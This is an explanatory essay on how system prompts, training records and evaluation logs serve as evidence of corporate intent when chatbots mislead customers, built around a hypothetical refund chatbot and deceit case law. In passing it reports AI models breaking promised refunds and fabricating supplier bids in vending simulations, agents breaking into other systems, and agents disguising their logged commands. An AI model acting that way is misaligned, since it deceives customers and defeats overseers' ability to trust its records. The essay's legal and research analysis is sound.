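# System prompts and training records as evidence of intent when AI deceives users

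## The records an AI system leaves and what they are asked to prove

A system prompt is the written instructions a company gives an AI model before the user's first message. Training records are the examples, ratings and settings engineers used to train the model. Both are ordinary business documents, but either may become evidence when a chatbot gives a customer false information, because courts and regulators may need to decide whether the company intended the falsehood, knew of it or ignored the risk. Questioning the chatbot would settle little, so these decisions depend heavily on what the company wrote down, tested and kept.

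Some of this evidence has no close counterpart in older fraud cases. A sales manager can hint to staff that refunds are bad for business without writing it down. Someone who wants a chatbot to act on the same message generally has to write an instruction, pick training examples or choose a score for training to increase, each of which leaves a file.

In a hypothetical case, a broadband company offers refunds to some departing customers, but its support chatbot tells those customers that no refund is available. The company is the deployer, meaning that it offers a product that runs on an AI model. Another firm, the developer, trained and supplied the model.

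### How the chatbot came about

The developer first trains a model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant, so engineers fine-tune it. They train it on examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its attempts, and adjust it to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. A behaviour policy, which describes how the model should and should not act, often guides the rating. Testers then give the model sets of questions and store the inputs, outputs and scores in evaluation logs. A red team, whose job is to provoke failures, reports what it tried and what went wrong.

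The broadband company arrives late in this process. It pays for access to the finished model, writes a system prompt, connects its help pages, perhaps fine-tunes the model again on its own past support chats, and puts the chatbot on its website. Both firms go on changing things afterwards. The usual arrangement looks like this, though contracts vary:

| Step | Records | Usual holder | How easily they change |
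|---|---|---|---|
| First training | Text collection, training settings | Developer | Fixed for one model; the next model gets a new set |
| Fine-tuning | Examples, ratings, reward settings, behaviour policy | Developer, and the deployer if it tunes the model itself | Staff can overwrite the files; the model changes only with more training |
| Testing | Evaluation logs, red-team reports | Whoever ran the test: developer, deployer or outside tester | Each run gives new results; old ones last only if someone stores them |
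| Release | System prompt, help pages, approvals | Deployer | Anyone with access can edit a prompt in minutes |
| Live use | Chat logs, complaints | Deployer, often the developer too | Routine deletion may remove them |
| Updates | Change notes, earlier versions of model and prompt | Developer for the model, deployer for the prompt | The developer may retire the old model altogether |

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) list the model, its data, its documentation and its logs among the things that one side of an AI lawsuit typically controls, in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. They consider documentation the most revealing of these because it records design decisions that an outsider could hardly infer. They also note that courts protect people and companies more strongly from forced disclosure when they are not parties to the dispute. This could make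 evidence harder to obtain in the refund case, since the developer might not be a party to a customer's suit against the broadband company.

The system prompt is the least stable item in the table. Willison (2026), a software developer who collects system prompts, published a passage from the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The passage covers how to answer questions about an export-controls episode that happened after the model's training data ended. Anthropic changed the model's answers without retraining it. A company could add an instruction to deny refunds just as quickly and remove it by the evening. Unless the company kept old versions, the prompt on file the next day would not show the instruction.

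Outside testers usually have few of these records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party testing has meant sending questions to a model through an external interface. These testers have the questions, the answers and their own reports, but cannot see the training data or how the developer's staff interpreted the results. The exceptions are recent. In March 2026, for example, the evaluation group METR placed one person inside Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the company's internal monitoring.

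Even a full set of documents can omit important facts. Cen and colleagues describe FST, a program for analysing DNA evidence. Its source code left out some weakly informative data, and this choice later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Neither the published method nor the documentation had made the choice apparent. Likewise, a behaviour policy that requires honesty about refunds is evidence of what someone wanted, but only indirect evidence of how the chatbot works.

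The digital-rights group EFF (2026) told the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, that every AI system reflects subjective design choices at every stage and that no "unaltered" baseline exists. EFF was arguing against a proposed FTC policy, but its description of how developers build models is hard to dispute. Showing that a company shaped its chatbot's answers therefore proves very little about its intent. The useful evidence shows in which direction the company shaped them, and why.

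### Three meanings of deception

People who agree that a chatbot deceived a customer may be agreeing about different things.

In consumer law, deception depends on the likely effect on the audience. The FTC (2016), restating a 1983 policy, treats a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or decide. The company's state of mind is not part of the test. A false statement that no refund is available would very probably meet it, regardless of what happened inside the company or the model.

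Fraud is roughly a knowing falsehood. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) borrows the philosopher Markus Kneer's account of how lay people understand deception, in which someone presents a falsehood as fact, knows it is false, and intends the listener to believe it. This account is not a rule of any one jurisdiction, and many courts accept something short of knowledge. But fraud still requires some guilty state of mind, and the records matter most where a claim depends on it.

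When AI researchers call a model deceptive, they often mean something about the model itself. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception as systems inducing false beliefs "to secure self-beneficial outcomes". *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for calling a model strategically deceptive: it pursues an objective, it internally represents that misleading the listener advances that objective, and it chooses a misleading output on that basis. None of these conditions concerns a company, so a model could meet them even if everyone at the broadband firm was appalled. The firm could also commit fraud through a model with no objective beyond following its instructions.

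A hallucination, by contrast, is a plausible falsehood that serves no aim. The model produces it because its training favoured fluent, likely-looking text. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in July as a proposal for comment, concerns companies that distort their systems' outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives, as the FTC (2026) put it in its announcement. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that the agency distinguishes such deliberate steering from hallucinations because inaccuracies from the limits of the technology generally do not raise the same concerns. Still, "hallucination" describes only a cause inside the model. The company may have known that the model kept making the same mistake, and the customer who goes without a refund is equally misled.

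A reader of a developer's test results needs to know what the testers meant by "deception". Shi and colleagues use the unqualified word for any output that systematically induces false beliefs, including hallucinated citations. The much narrower grading instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exclude ordinary factual error and clearly presented fiction, and they count withheld information only where the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a false impression. The same chat transcript could therefore raise the deception score at a company that uses the broad definition but not at one that uses the narrow definition.

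The transcript alone will not reveal the cause either. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement. The model may have lacked accurate information and filled the gap. It may have had mixed evidence and sided with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or the false belief may serve an objective the model has, such as keeping the user engaged. The transcript would be identical in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires other evidence.

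### The refund chatbot in four versions

Suppose, then, that the broadband chatbot gives the same false answer in four different companies.

In version A, the system prompt instructs the model to tell customers that no refund is available. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", accepts that there is good evidence that models will deceive when instructed to. The open questions in this version are who wrote the instruction and whether that person knew it was untrue. If a refund scheme began in March, an instruction written in February could have been accurate at the time and become false later.

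In version B the prompt contains only "maximise retention". Nobody has mentioned refunds, and the false answer is a means to the prompt's stated goal. Andon Labs has produced something close to this in tests where models run a simulated vending-machine business. Claude Opus 4.6, with the goal of making as much money as it could, agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then did not pay, reasoning that "every dollar matters", according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the model's successor fabricating supplier bids while reaching a record average balance of $11,182. These are simulations, and a real support desk has customers who complain, but the results make it harder to argue that a bare commercial target could never lead a model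 to cheat.

Version C has a prompt that does not address the matter. The pressure came from earlier training, when engineers fine-tuned the model on past support chats and gave higher rewards to those after which the customer stayed. If some human agents had kept customers by being vague or dishonest about refunds, the training would have made that behaviour more likely without anyone typing a false sentence in the prompt. Reward settings are strong evidence of what the training favoured but weaker evidence of what anyone chose, because they can contain accidents. Charnock and colleagues mention a configuration error at Anthropic that made rewards depend partly on the model's private working notes in 8% of training episodes.

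In version D, nothing in the prompt or the training encourages the lie, but testers had seen the chatbot deny valid refunds before launch, and the company launched it anyway. Because no document suggests a purpose to deceive, the claim is about what the company knew. The lie is not necessarily a hallucination. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reviews experiments in which models misled people strategically although no researcher had set deception as an objective and no reward had favoured it. The company's liability, though, probably depends less on what happened inside the model than on what the testers found and whom they told.

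How firmly a test shows something is open to dispute. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) ran 120 test conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had an AI judge mark each one for deception. The judge assessed only the transcripts, not what the model intended. In the baseline set-up, 82% of the conversations passed. When other judges marked the same transcripts, the pass rate ranged from 80% to 95%. Two of the judges had pass rates only two points apart, yet they agreed on just 10 of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged. In version D, a plaintiff and the company would both quote real results, the plaintiff from the harshest judge and the company from the mildest.

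### From a record to a finding

Five steps connect a document to a finding that a company meant to deceive users or knew that it was deceiving them, and any of these steps can fail.

The record must be genuine, complete and in force at the time. For a system prompt, that means the version that was live during this customer's chat, and the text alone may not be enough. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), a study of models that people run on their own computers, concludes that an investigator relying on a generated text should also bring the model manifests and configuration files that explain how the software produced it. Logs can be incomplete even if no one tampered with them later. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how AI agents inside OpenAI had broken into another company's systems, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts,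 largely because of technical resets and runs that ended early. Charnock and colleagues add that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, the agents had used tricks that made the recorded commands differ from the real ones. A support chatbot has far less scope for such tricks, but it still isn't safe to assume that its log is complete and accurate.

Someone whose state of mind counts in law must also have written, approved or read the record. That is less certain than it used to be. In the Microsoft pipeline, one model drafts the scoring rules and writes the test cases, another can play the customer, and a model judges the result. Fogliato and colleagues want researchers to review the rules before scoring starts, but the pipeline doesn't require anyone to read the transcripts afterwards. Failed tests are poor evidence that anyone knew of the problem if no one opened them.

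The record must also concern the specific falsehood at issue. A court can learn almost nothing about refunds from a deception score averaged over invented citations, overstated abilities and false premises. The written specification that Fogliato and colleagues attach to every result helps, because it states the behaviour tested, the setting, and which models played each part. A red-team report that the chatbot will invent a discount code under heavy pressure is more closely related, but it still concerns a different falsehood.

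The fourth link depends on what the claimant is trying to prove. To prove intent, the claimant must show that the record helped cause the output. One can test this by running the chatbot many times with the suspect instruction and many times without it, then comparing how often the false answer appears. Repeated runs are needed because the same input can yield different answers. Shi and colleagues list a similar comparison, under different incentives, among the ways to detect strategic deception. The test needs the original model, which Cen and colleagues warn may no longer be available after an update or retirement. To prove knowledge, a record such as a test log need not have caused the output, but it must predate the false answer, cover the same version of the chatbot or one close to it, and show the failure often enough for a reader to expect more.

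Finally, the innocent explanations must be less likely than the guilty one. Cen and colleagues describe an argument about "model multiplicity": many explanations may fit the same observed outputs, while only some of them bear on liability. For the refund chatbot the innocent candidates include an out-of-date help page, a refund rule so badly worded that the model misread it, and a hallucination. How far a record helps against these can be put as a ratio:

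odds of intent after seeing the record = odds before × (chance of such a record if the company intended the lie ÷ chance of such a record if it did not)

In an invented example, 90% of deceitful broadband firms and 60% of honest ones have "maximise retention" in their prompts, so finding the phrase multiplies the odds that a firm is deceitful by only 1.5. If half of the deceitful firms but only 1% of the honest ones have an instruction to deny refunds that exist, finding that instruction multiplies the odds by 50. Courts do not do this calculation, and nobody has the real percentages. But because honest companies also want to keep their customers, the retention target in version B is weak evidence by itself, even though a jury may find it distasteful.

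## Intent, knowledge and recklessness in the law of deceit

The law of deceit grades guilty states of mind, and a record that proves one grade may fall short of another. Suppose that a product manager at the broadband company decides to put the refund chatbot on the website. The manager's state of mind could be any of these:

| State of mind | What it means | The manager, for example |
|---|---|---|
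| Purpose | Wanting the result | Wants departing customers to believe there is no refund |
| Oblique intent | Wanting something else while foreseeing the result as virtually certain | Wants only to keep customers, but sees that the chatbot is virtually certain to deny them refunds |
| Knowledge | Being aware that a fact is true | Has read chats in which the chatbot denies valid refunds |
| Willful blindness | Believing a fact is probably true and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it | Suspects that it does, and takes refund questions out of the weekly test |
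| Recklessness | Going ahead despite a serious risk that one knows of or, in some courts, could not have missed | Hears that the refund answers are unreliable and launches anyway |
| Negligence | Failing to take reasonable care | Never thinks to check the refund answers |

Most of the difficult cases fall between purpose and negligence.

Lawyers often illustrate oblique intent with a man who blows up an aeroplane to collect the insurance on its cargo. He does not want to kill the crew, but he knows that they will almost certainly die. In *R v Woollin* (1998) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed juries to find intention in a murder case if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. The Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes, would instead class this state of mind as knowledge.

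Oblique intent is hard to apply to chatbots because they have so many conversations. If the refund chatbot handles 10,000 valid requests and wrongly denies 2% of them, the manager can expect it to mislead about 200 customers, although the risk to any one customer is small. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, advises against treating this kind of statistical prediction as intent, since the maker of almost any mass product can predict some injuries. A 2% failure rate is better evidence of knowledge or recklessness. If the chatbot denied nearly every valid request, it would almost certainly mislead each customer who made one, and the claim of oblique intent would be much stronger.

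### The cases that fixed the definitions

English deceit law took its modern form in *Derry v Peek* (1889). A tramway company in Plymouth claimed in its prospectus that it had the right to run trams by steam, but it needed consent from the Board of Trade, a government department. The directors assumed that consent was a formality, and the Board then refused it for most of the line. Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors and lost. Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, careless whether it is true or false. He treated the third case as an instance of the second, because a reckless speaker has no real belief in the statement.

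An honest belief was therefore a defence even if it was unreasonable. But Herschell added that weak grounds for a belief are evidence that the speaker did not hold it, and that someone who shuts his eyes to the facts has no honest belief.

In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), American investors sued the accounting firm that audited a small Chicago brokerage, alleging that it had carelessly missed a fraud. The brokerage's president had persuaded them to put money into accounts that did not exist, and he hid the scheme partly by forbidding staff to open his mail. The investors argued that a competent auditor would have discovered the mail rule. The US Supreme Court held that negligence was not enough for a private claim under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. The investors had to prove scienter, which the Court defined as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive,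 manipulate, or defraud" (quoted in the National Law Review's *Can AI Act With Scienter?*, 2024).

A footnote left open whether recklessness would be enough. Many lower courts have since accepted it, and the National Law Review gives a common formula, which defines recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading people, where the defendant either knows of the danger or must have noticed it because it is so obvious. Under *Derry*, the manager's honest belief that the chatbot was accurate would defeat a fraud claim, however foolish the belief. Under the American formula, a jury might still find the manager reckless because the problem was too obvious to miss. The difference may be small in practice, since a jury that thinks a danger was obvious will seldom believe a defendant who claims not to have noticed it.

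Willful blindness has a narrower definition, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Global-Tech's subsidiary Pentalpha bought a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment* recounts that Pentalpha then asked an American patent lawyer for an opinion that it had the right to use the design, without telling the lawyer that it had copied SEB's product.

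The claim in *Global-Tech v. SEB* required knowledge that the sales infringed a patent. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference to a known risk" as knowledge (quoted in Arner, 2011, *A Summary of the Supreme Court's Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.*), but the Supreme Court rejected that standard. According to Mondaq, the Court objected that a known risk was enough to meet it, with no active effort to avoid the truth. The Court instead required that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha, the defendant, still lost because the Court could see no reason to keep its lawyer uninformed except to be able to deny knowledge later.

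A manager who is too busy to open test reports is therefore at most reckless, but a manager who thinks false refund denials are probably common and tells the testers to stop writing them down meets both parts of the test. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* suggests the ruling could extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

Companies sometimes defend a false statement by finding a reading of the rules that makes it true. *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.*, a 2023 U.S. Supreme Court decision, limits this defence under the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for government money. Pharmacies had to report their "usual and customary" prices to government health programmes. Whistleblowers alleged that the pharmacies reported their higher list prices while knowing that the phrase covered their widely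 offered discounts. JD Supra explains that the lower court's approach would have protected any company that could identify a reasonable reading after the fact. The justices unanimously rejected that approach and held that the test for knowledge is what the defendant actually knew and believed.

In the refund case, suppose the company's terms promise refunds for "unused service", and its lawyers later argue that this could mean equipment only. If emails from the time show that the manager thought it covered monthly fees, the lawyers' reading would not disprove knowledge under the *SuperValu* rule. That rule formally covers only claims on the government, but the Court based it partly on the ordinary law of fraud. The rule can also help defendants, since an email showing that the manager sincerely read the terms as equipment-only would be evidence against knowledge, even if a court later rejected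 that reading.

### Inferring a state of mind from documents

Few people write down that they plan to deceive someone, so courts usually have to infer it.

Motive is the most familiar clue, but ordinary commercial motives count for little. Federal courts in New York have long discounted goals that nearly every company shares, such as a wish to appear profitable. In securities cases, plaintiffs look for a more personal motive, usually by showing that executives sold shares while the price was inflated. King, Roman and Lucien (2026), in *Operational AI Washing*, advise defence lawyers to check the trading records early, because executives who held their shares or sold them under an existing plan are harder to accuse of fraud. The broadband manager's equivalent might be a bonus that depends on not paying refunds. Opportunity, such as permission to edit the system prompt, shows that someone could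 have caused the lie, but many honest employees have the same permission.

Warnings from the time are usually better evidence. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, gives the example of Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour in San Francisco. People had repeatedly told her that the dogs were dangerous, there had been about 30 earlier incidents, and she admitted being too weak to control the dogs. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder without any evidence that she wanted to kill. The case shows how warnings can establish that a person was aware of a risk, but it concerned violence under California law, so it is little help with the elements of fraud.

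King and colleagues argue that an internal warning can help the defence, because healthy companies debate their technical problems. They are right about the warning itself, which careful firms may generate more often than careless ones, but the company's response matters more. If engineers report false refund denials on Monday and the manager pauses the chatbot on Tuesday, the warning is evidence of diligence. If the manager reads it and then tells customers that the chatbot's refund answers are reliable, the warning counts against the company. King and colleagues concede that the defence "collapses" when a company's public statements are generic while its internal records show specific known risks.

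A departure from normal practice can also be evidence of a company's state of mind. Pentalpha followed normal practice when it asked for a legal opinion, but departed from it by hiding the copying from the lawyer. If the broadband company reviews every prompt change except the one that affects refunds, a court will want to know why. The reason might be innocent, such as an emergency update, so the evidence has to include the company's usual practice.

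Courts can distinguish purpose from mere knowledge by asking how closely a company tailored its conduct to the wrongdoing. Just Security contrasts Backpage, a classified-ads site, with the delivery company FedEx. Backpage staff edited prostitution advertisements to hide what they were selling and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Two senior officers pleaded guilty. Prosecutors accused FedEx of continuing to ship drugs for illegal online pharmacies after government warnings, but FedEx had served those pharmacies much as it served everyone else. The government dropped the case four days into the trial without explaining why, so it is unclear whether this distinction was the reason. A general instruction to "maximise retention" would be closer to FedEx's standard service, while an instruction written only for customers who ask about refunds would be closer to Backpage's editing.

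### How strong the inference must be

For an American securities lawsuit to go forward, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 (PSLRA) requires investors to allege specific facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. They generally have to do this without the company's internal files, because the Act also halts discovery while a judge considers a motion to dismiss.

The Supreme Court explained what counts as a "strong inference" of scienter in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007). Investors accused Tellabs, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks, of hiding weak demand for its main product. The Court told judges to assume that the investors' factual allegations are true, read them together and compare the guilty explanation with the innocent ones. A complaint survives if a reasonable person would find the inference of scienter cogent and at least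 as compelling as any opposing inference. Failure to allege a motive counts against the investors but does not automatically defeat their claim.

The investors therefore prevail at this stage if the competing inferences are equally strong, though at trial they must show that scienter is more likely than not. Justice Scalia thought this too generous. He wrote that if a jade falcon disappeared from a room that only A and B could enter, nobody would call the inference that B took it "strong".

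Most fraud claims outside securities law do not face this statutory test. Federal procedure generally lets plaintiffs allege a state of mind in broad terms, though they must be specific about the false statement. But the comparison is useful in any fraud case. The likelihood ratio, the multiplier applied earlier to the odds of intent, expresses it as a number.

In version B of the refund chatbot, the phrase "maximise retention" had an invented likelihood ratio of 1.5. If one such firm in ten means to deceive its customers, the odds of intent start at 1 to 9, and the prompt raises them only to 1 to 6.

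Now add two more records. The retention team asked to skip the usual pre-launch review, which 40% of deceitful firms but 10% of honest ones would do, a ratio of 4. Staff then reported false refund denials and nobody acted for three weeks, which 60% of deceitful firms but 20% of honest ones would allow, a ratio of 3. Together:

1/9 × 1.5 × 4 × 3 = 2

The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of intent, or a probability of about 67%. That would pass the *Tellabs* test, although none of the three records would have been enough on its own.

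Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each new record adds independent information. An honest but badly understaffed company might skip the review and ignore the complaints for the same reason. If 45% of honest firms that skipped the review would also ignore the complaints, the last ratio falls from 3 to about 1.33 and the final odds to about 0.9 to 1, so the same documents would fall narrowly short of the standard of proof. Such a company would benefit from showing how understaffed it was, even though that evidence might help a plaintiff prove negligence.

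Weighing the inferences is harder when there are several innocent explanations. Suppose a judge puts the probability of deliberate deception at 40%, a badly worded refund rule at 35% and a hallucination at 25%. Deception is more likely than either innocent explanation alone, but less likely than the two combined. The phrase "any opposing inference" suggests that this complaint could survive, but a 40% probability of deception would not be enough to win at trial.

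### Exaggerated AI claims in court

Investor lawsuits over "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI can do, show how judges make these comparisons. CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) counted 87 securities class actions with AI-related allegations from 2021 to March 2026, of which 37 alleged AI washing. The AI-washing suits concern what executives told investors, so they are simpler than the refund case in that a person made the false statement.

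Judges have demanded a lot from plaintiffs in AI-related securities suits. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) examined nine rulings in suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025. The court dismissed at least some of the claims in every one. *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules* (Bongiorno, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) finds that suits survive only where investors identify specific, verifiable statements and allege that internal facts contradicted them at the time.

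An investor suit against TELUS International lacked such facts, and a New York court dismissed it in August 2026. The investors alleged that the company had no AI technology of its own and that its flagship generative-AI product was little more than another firm's chatbot with a new interface. They relied partly on four unnamed former employees, but three of these could speak only about one division that TELUS had acquired. According to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Grants Motion To Dismiss Securities Class Action* (2026), the judge found no sign that the former chief executive knew of facts that made the statements false. The investors had not identified any "specific contradictory information" that the defendants possessed, or when the defendants received it. The judge also refused to infer knowledge simply because AI was central to the business.

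The clearest recent example of a court accepting allegations of scienter involved SoundHound AI, a voice-recognition company, though the statements at issue were about its accounting. In May 2026 a California judge let investors sue over four statements about repairs to the company's financial controls, including one that it had automated part of its bookkeeping. Former employees described manual processes at a business SoundHound had bought, and the company's annual report contradicted some of the other statements. According to A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Grants In Part And Denies In Part* (2026), the judge inferred knowledge because the two executives had personally signed certifications about the controls, the company had few layers of management, and one witness alleged that the chief executive approved vendor invoices. The certifications would not have been enough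 alone, but with the other facts they connected the executives to the work they had described.

The facts of the case against GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods, are closer to AI washing. The company had told investors that it used "complex AI software", but investors alleged that staff did the calculations by hand. The Daily Journal notes that nine former employees who had worked directly on the logistics systems supported this allegation. In January 2025 a New York judge let the claim about AI continue. The ruling is good evidence of what investors must allege to show that a statement about AI is false. It is weaker evidence about scienter, because the suit also included claims over the company's share offering under a law that does not require a guilty state of mind. The investors later agreed to settle for $2.75 million (Ruscoe, 2025, *GigaCloud Investors Seek Final OK For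 $2.75M Deal In AI Suit*).

In other cases too, access to information alone has not been enough to prove knowledge. The National Law Review's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025) describes a ruling in which a software company's executives had access to "core operations information" and some of them left at allegedly suspicious times. The court found neither fact sufficient. In the Tesla litigation over self-driving claims, a former employee alleged that the Autopilot department "absolutely" knew that statements were exaggerated, but Law360 reports that the trial judge found this too vague to show even that Elon Musk's statements were false.

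Tesla also benefited from having warned investors that its driving technology was "highly complex" and constantly changing. According to *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026), a federal appeals court held in December 2025 that these warnings undercut the inference that Tesla had set its missed deadlines fraudulently. This reasoning suits predictions, which can be honest and still turn out wrong. It would be much less persuasive for a statement of present fact, since a dishonest company can warn that AI is complicated as easily as an honest one. The decision is also non-precedential (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 2025).

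Delaware's business court went further in a 2026 fraud case outside federal securities law and granted partial summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) concludes from the case that a company could be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by presenting its AI as a working product when it is not.

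## Which deception laws ask what the company meant or knew

The investors in these cases had to prove scienter because they were suing for fraud. A customer who loses a refund to a chatbot's false answer can often use a law that demands less, and so can a regulator. The table runs roughly from the least demanding laws to the most demanding:

| State of mind to prove | Law | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
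| None | Section 5 of the FTC Act | "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" |
| None | Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, like most state consumer statutes | "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" |
| None | EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | "deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer" |
| None | Australian Consumer Law, section 18 | "misleading or deceptive or is likely to mislead or deceive" |
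| Carelessness | Negligent misrepresentation, as many American courts define it | "fails to exercise reasonable care or competence" |
| Objective or effect | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person" |
| Knowledge, actual or implied | FTC civil penalties for breaking a rule | "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" |
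| Knowledge or recklessness | Common-law fraud | "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false" (*Derry v Peek*) |
| Intent | California's bot disclosure law | "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" |
| Intent | Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence or crime |
| Oppression, fraud or malice | Punitive damages in California | "oppression, fraud, or malice", by "clear and convincing evidence" |
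| Intent to defraud | Federal wire fraud, a crime | "scheme or artifice to defraud" |

### Laws that need no guilty state of mind

The test under Section 5 is the likely effect on reasonable consumers, so the FTC does not have to show that a claim actually deceived any particular consumer, as the media-policy group Free Press (2026) notes. A company is also unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the model. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that liability under consumer-protection law extends to what a company's autonomous agents do.

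Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so customers sue under state statutes. Most of these statutes also require no proof of intent, but some have exceptions. New Jersey's Consumer Fraud Act, for example, covers false statements whatever the company intended, but covers omissions only if the company knowingly concealed something and meant customers to rely on the concealment. A customer would need no evidence of intent if the chatbot said that no refund was available, but would need it if the chatbot distracted them with a discount and never mentioned refunds.

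European law is at least as strict. In a 2015 case about the cable company UPC, a Hungarian customer who was leaving the company asked which period the last bill covered, got the wrong date, and so paid two providers at once. The EU's Court of Justice held that giving the wrong date could be a misleading practice even though the error was unintentional and affected only one person.

### Carelessness and the Air Canada chatbot

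In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline did not accept applications after travel, as a page linked in the chatbot's answer stated. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling, but the airline refused his application.

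British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave inaccurate information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The member awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

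Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was. The tribunal member found the company careless without seeing any test results, prompts or training records. The missing records probably hurt the company more than the customer, since evidence that it regularly checked the chatbot's fare answers was about the only thing that could have shown reasonable care. The decision does not bind other courts, and many American states allow negligent misrepresentation claims only if the parties had a special relationship or the defendant's business was to supply information.

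### Laws that require knowledge or intent

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act. It can seek civil penalties, up to $53,088 per violation in 2025, if the company broke an FTC rule and knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the conduct was deceptive and against the rule. It can also penalise a company for a practice it has already ruled deceptive in a case against someone else, but only if the company actually knew the practice was unlawful. The FTC therefore sends companies letters describing such rulings. A letter in the broadband company's files would be evidence of knowledge even if every prompt and test log had disappeared.

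Common-law fraud requires knowledge or recklessness, as *Derry* and later American cases define them, and an intention that the victim rely on the falsehood. Punitive damages usually require more than liability for the loss. California's punitive-damages statute defines fraud as intentional deception, so if a company's records show only recklessness, customers might recover their money but not punitive damages. For wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that there was a scheme to obtain money or property by deception.

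California's bot disclosure law, enacted in 2018, requires several kinds of intent. The company must intend to mislead someone about whether they are talking to a bot, and must do so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the conversation. It must also be trying to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Disclosing that the bot is a bot is a complete defence, so the law would not cover a refund chatbot with a visible "AI assistant" label, even if it lied to users. A system prompt telling the model to pose as a human agent called Emma would be strong evidence of the first kind of intent but would prove little about the others.

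The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, shows how much an intent standard can narrow a law. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable care with high-risk systems. The legislature instead passed a short list of prohibitions, most of which depend on the developer's or deployer's intent. A company may not build or offer an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" suicide, violence or crime. It also may not build one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal effects alone are not enough to prove that intent.

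Suppose that a companion chatbot encourages a user to self-harm because its training rewarded long conversations. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas act, and would need evidence that someone intended more than long conversations. Transcripts of the harm might not be enough, so the case could depend on prompts, reward settings and emails. The act has no general ban on lying to customers, so it would not cover the refund chatbot. For that case, the attorney general would use the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which does not require proof of intent.

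Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act only partly requires purpose. It bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if the objective *or the effect* is to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory text, repeats this alternative, and the Act does not require an intention to cause harm. A record that reveals a manipulative objective can therefore help a regulator show that a system is unlawful before it has distorted many decisions, and strong evidence of the effect can make up for missing records.

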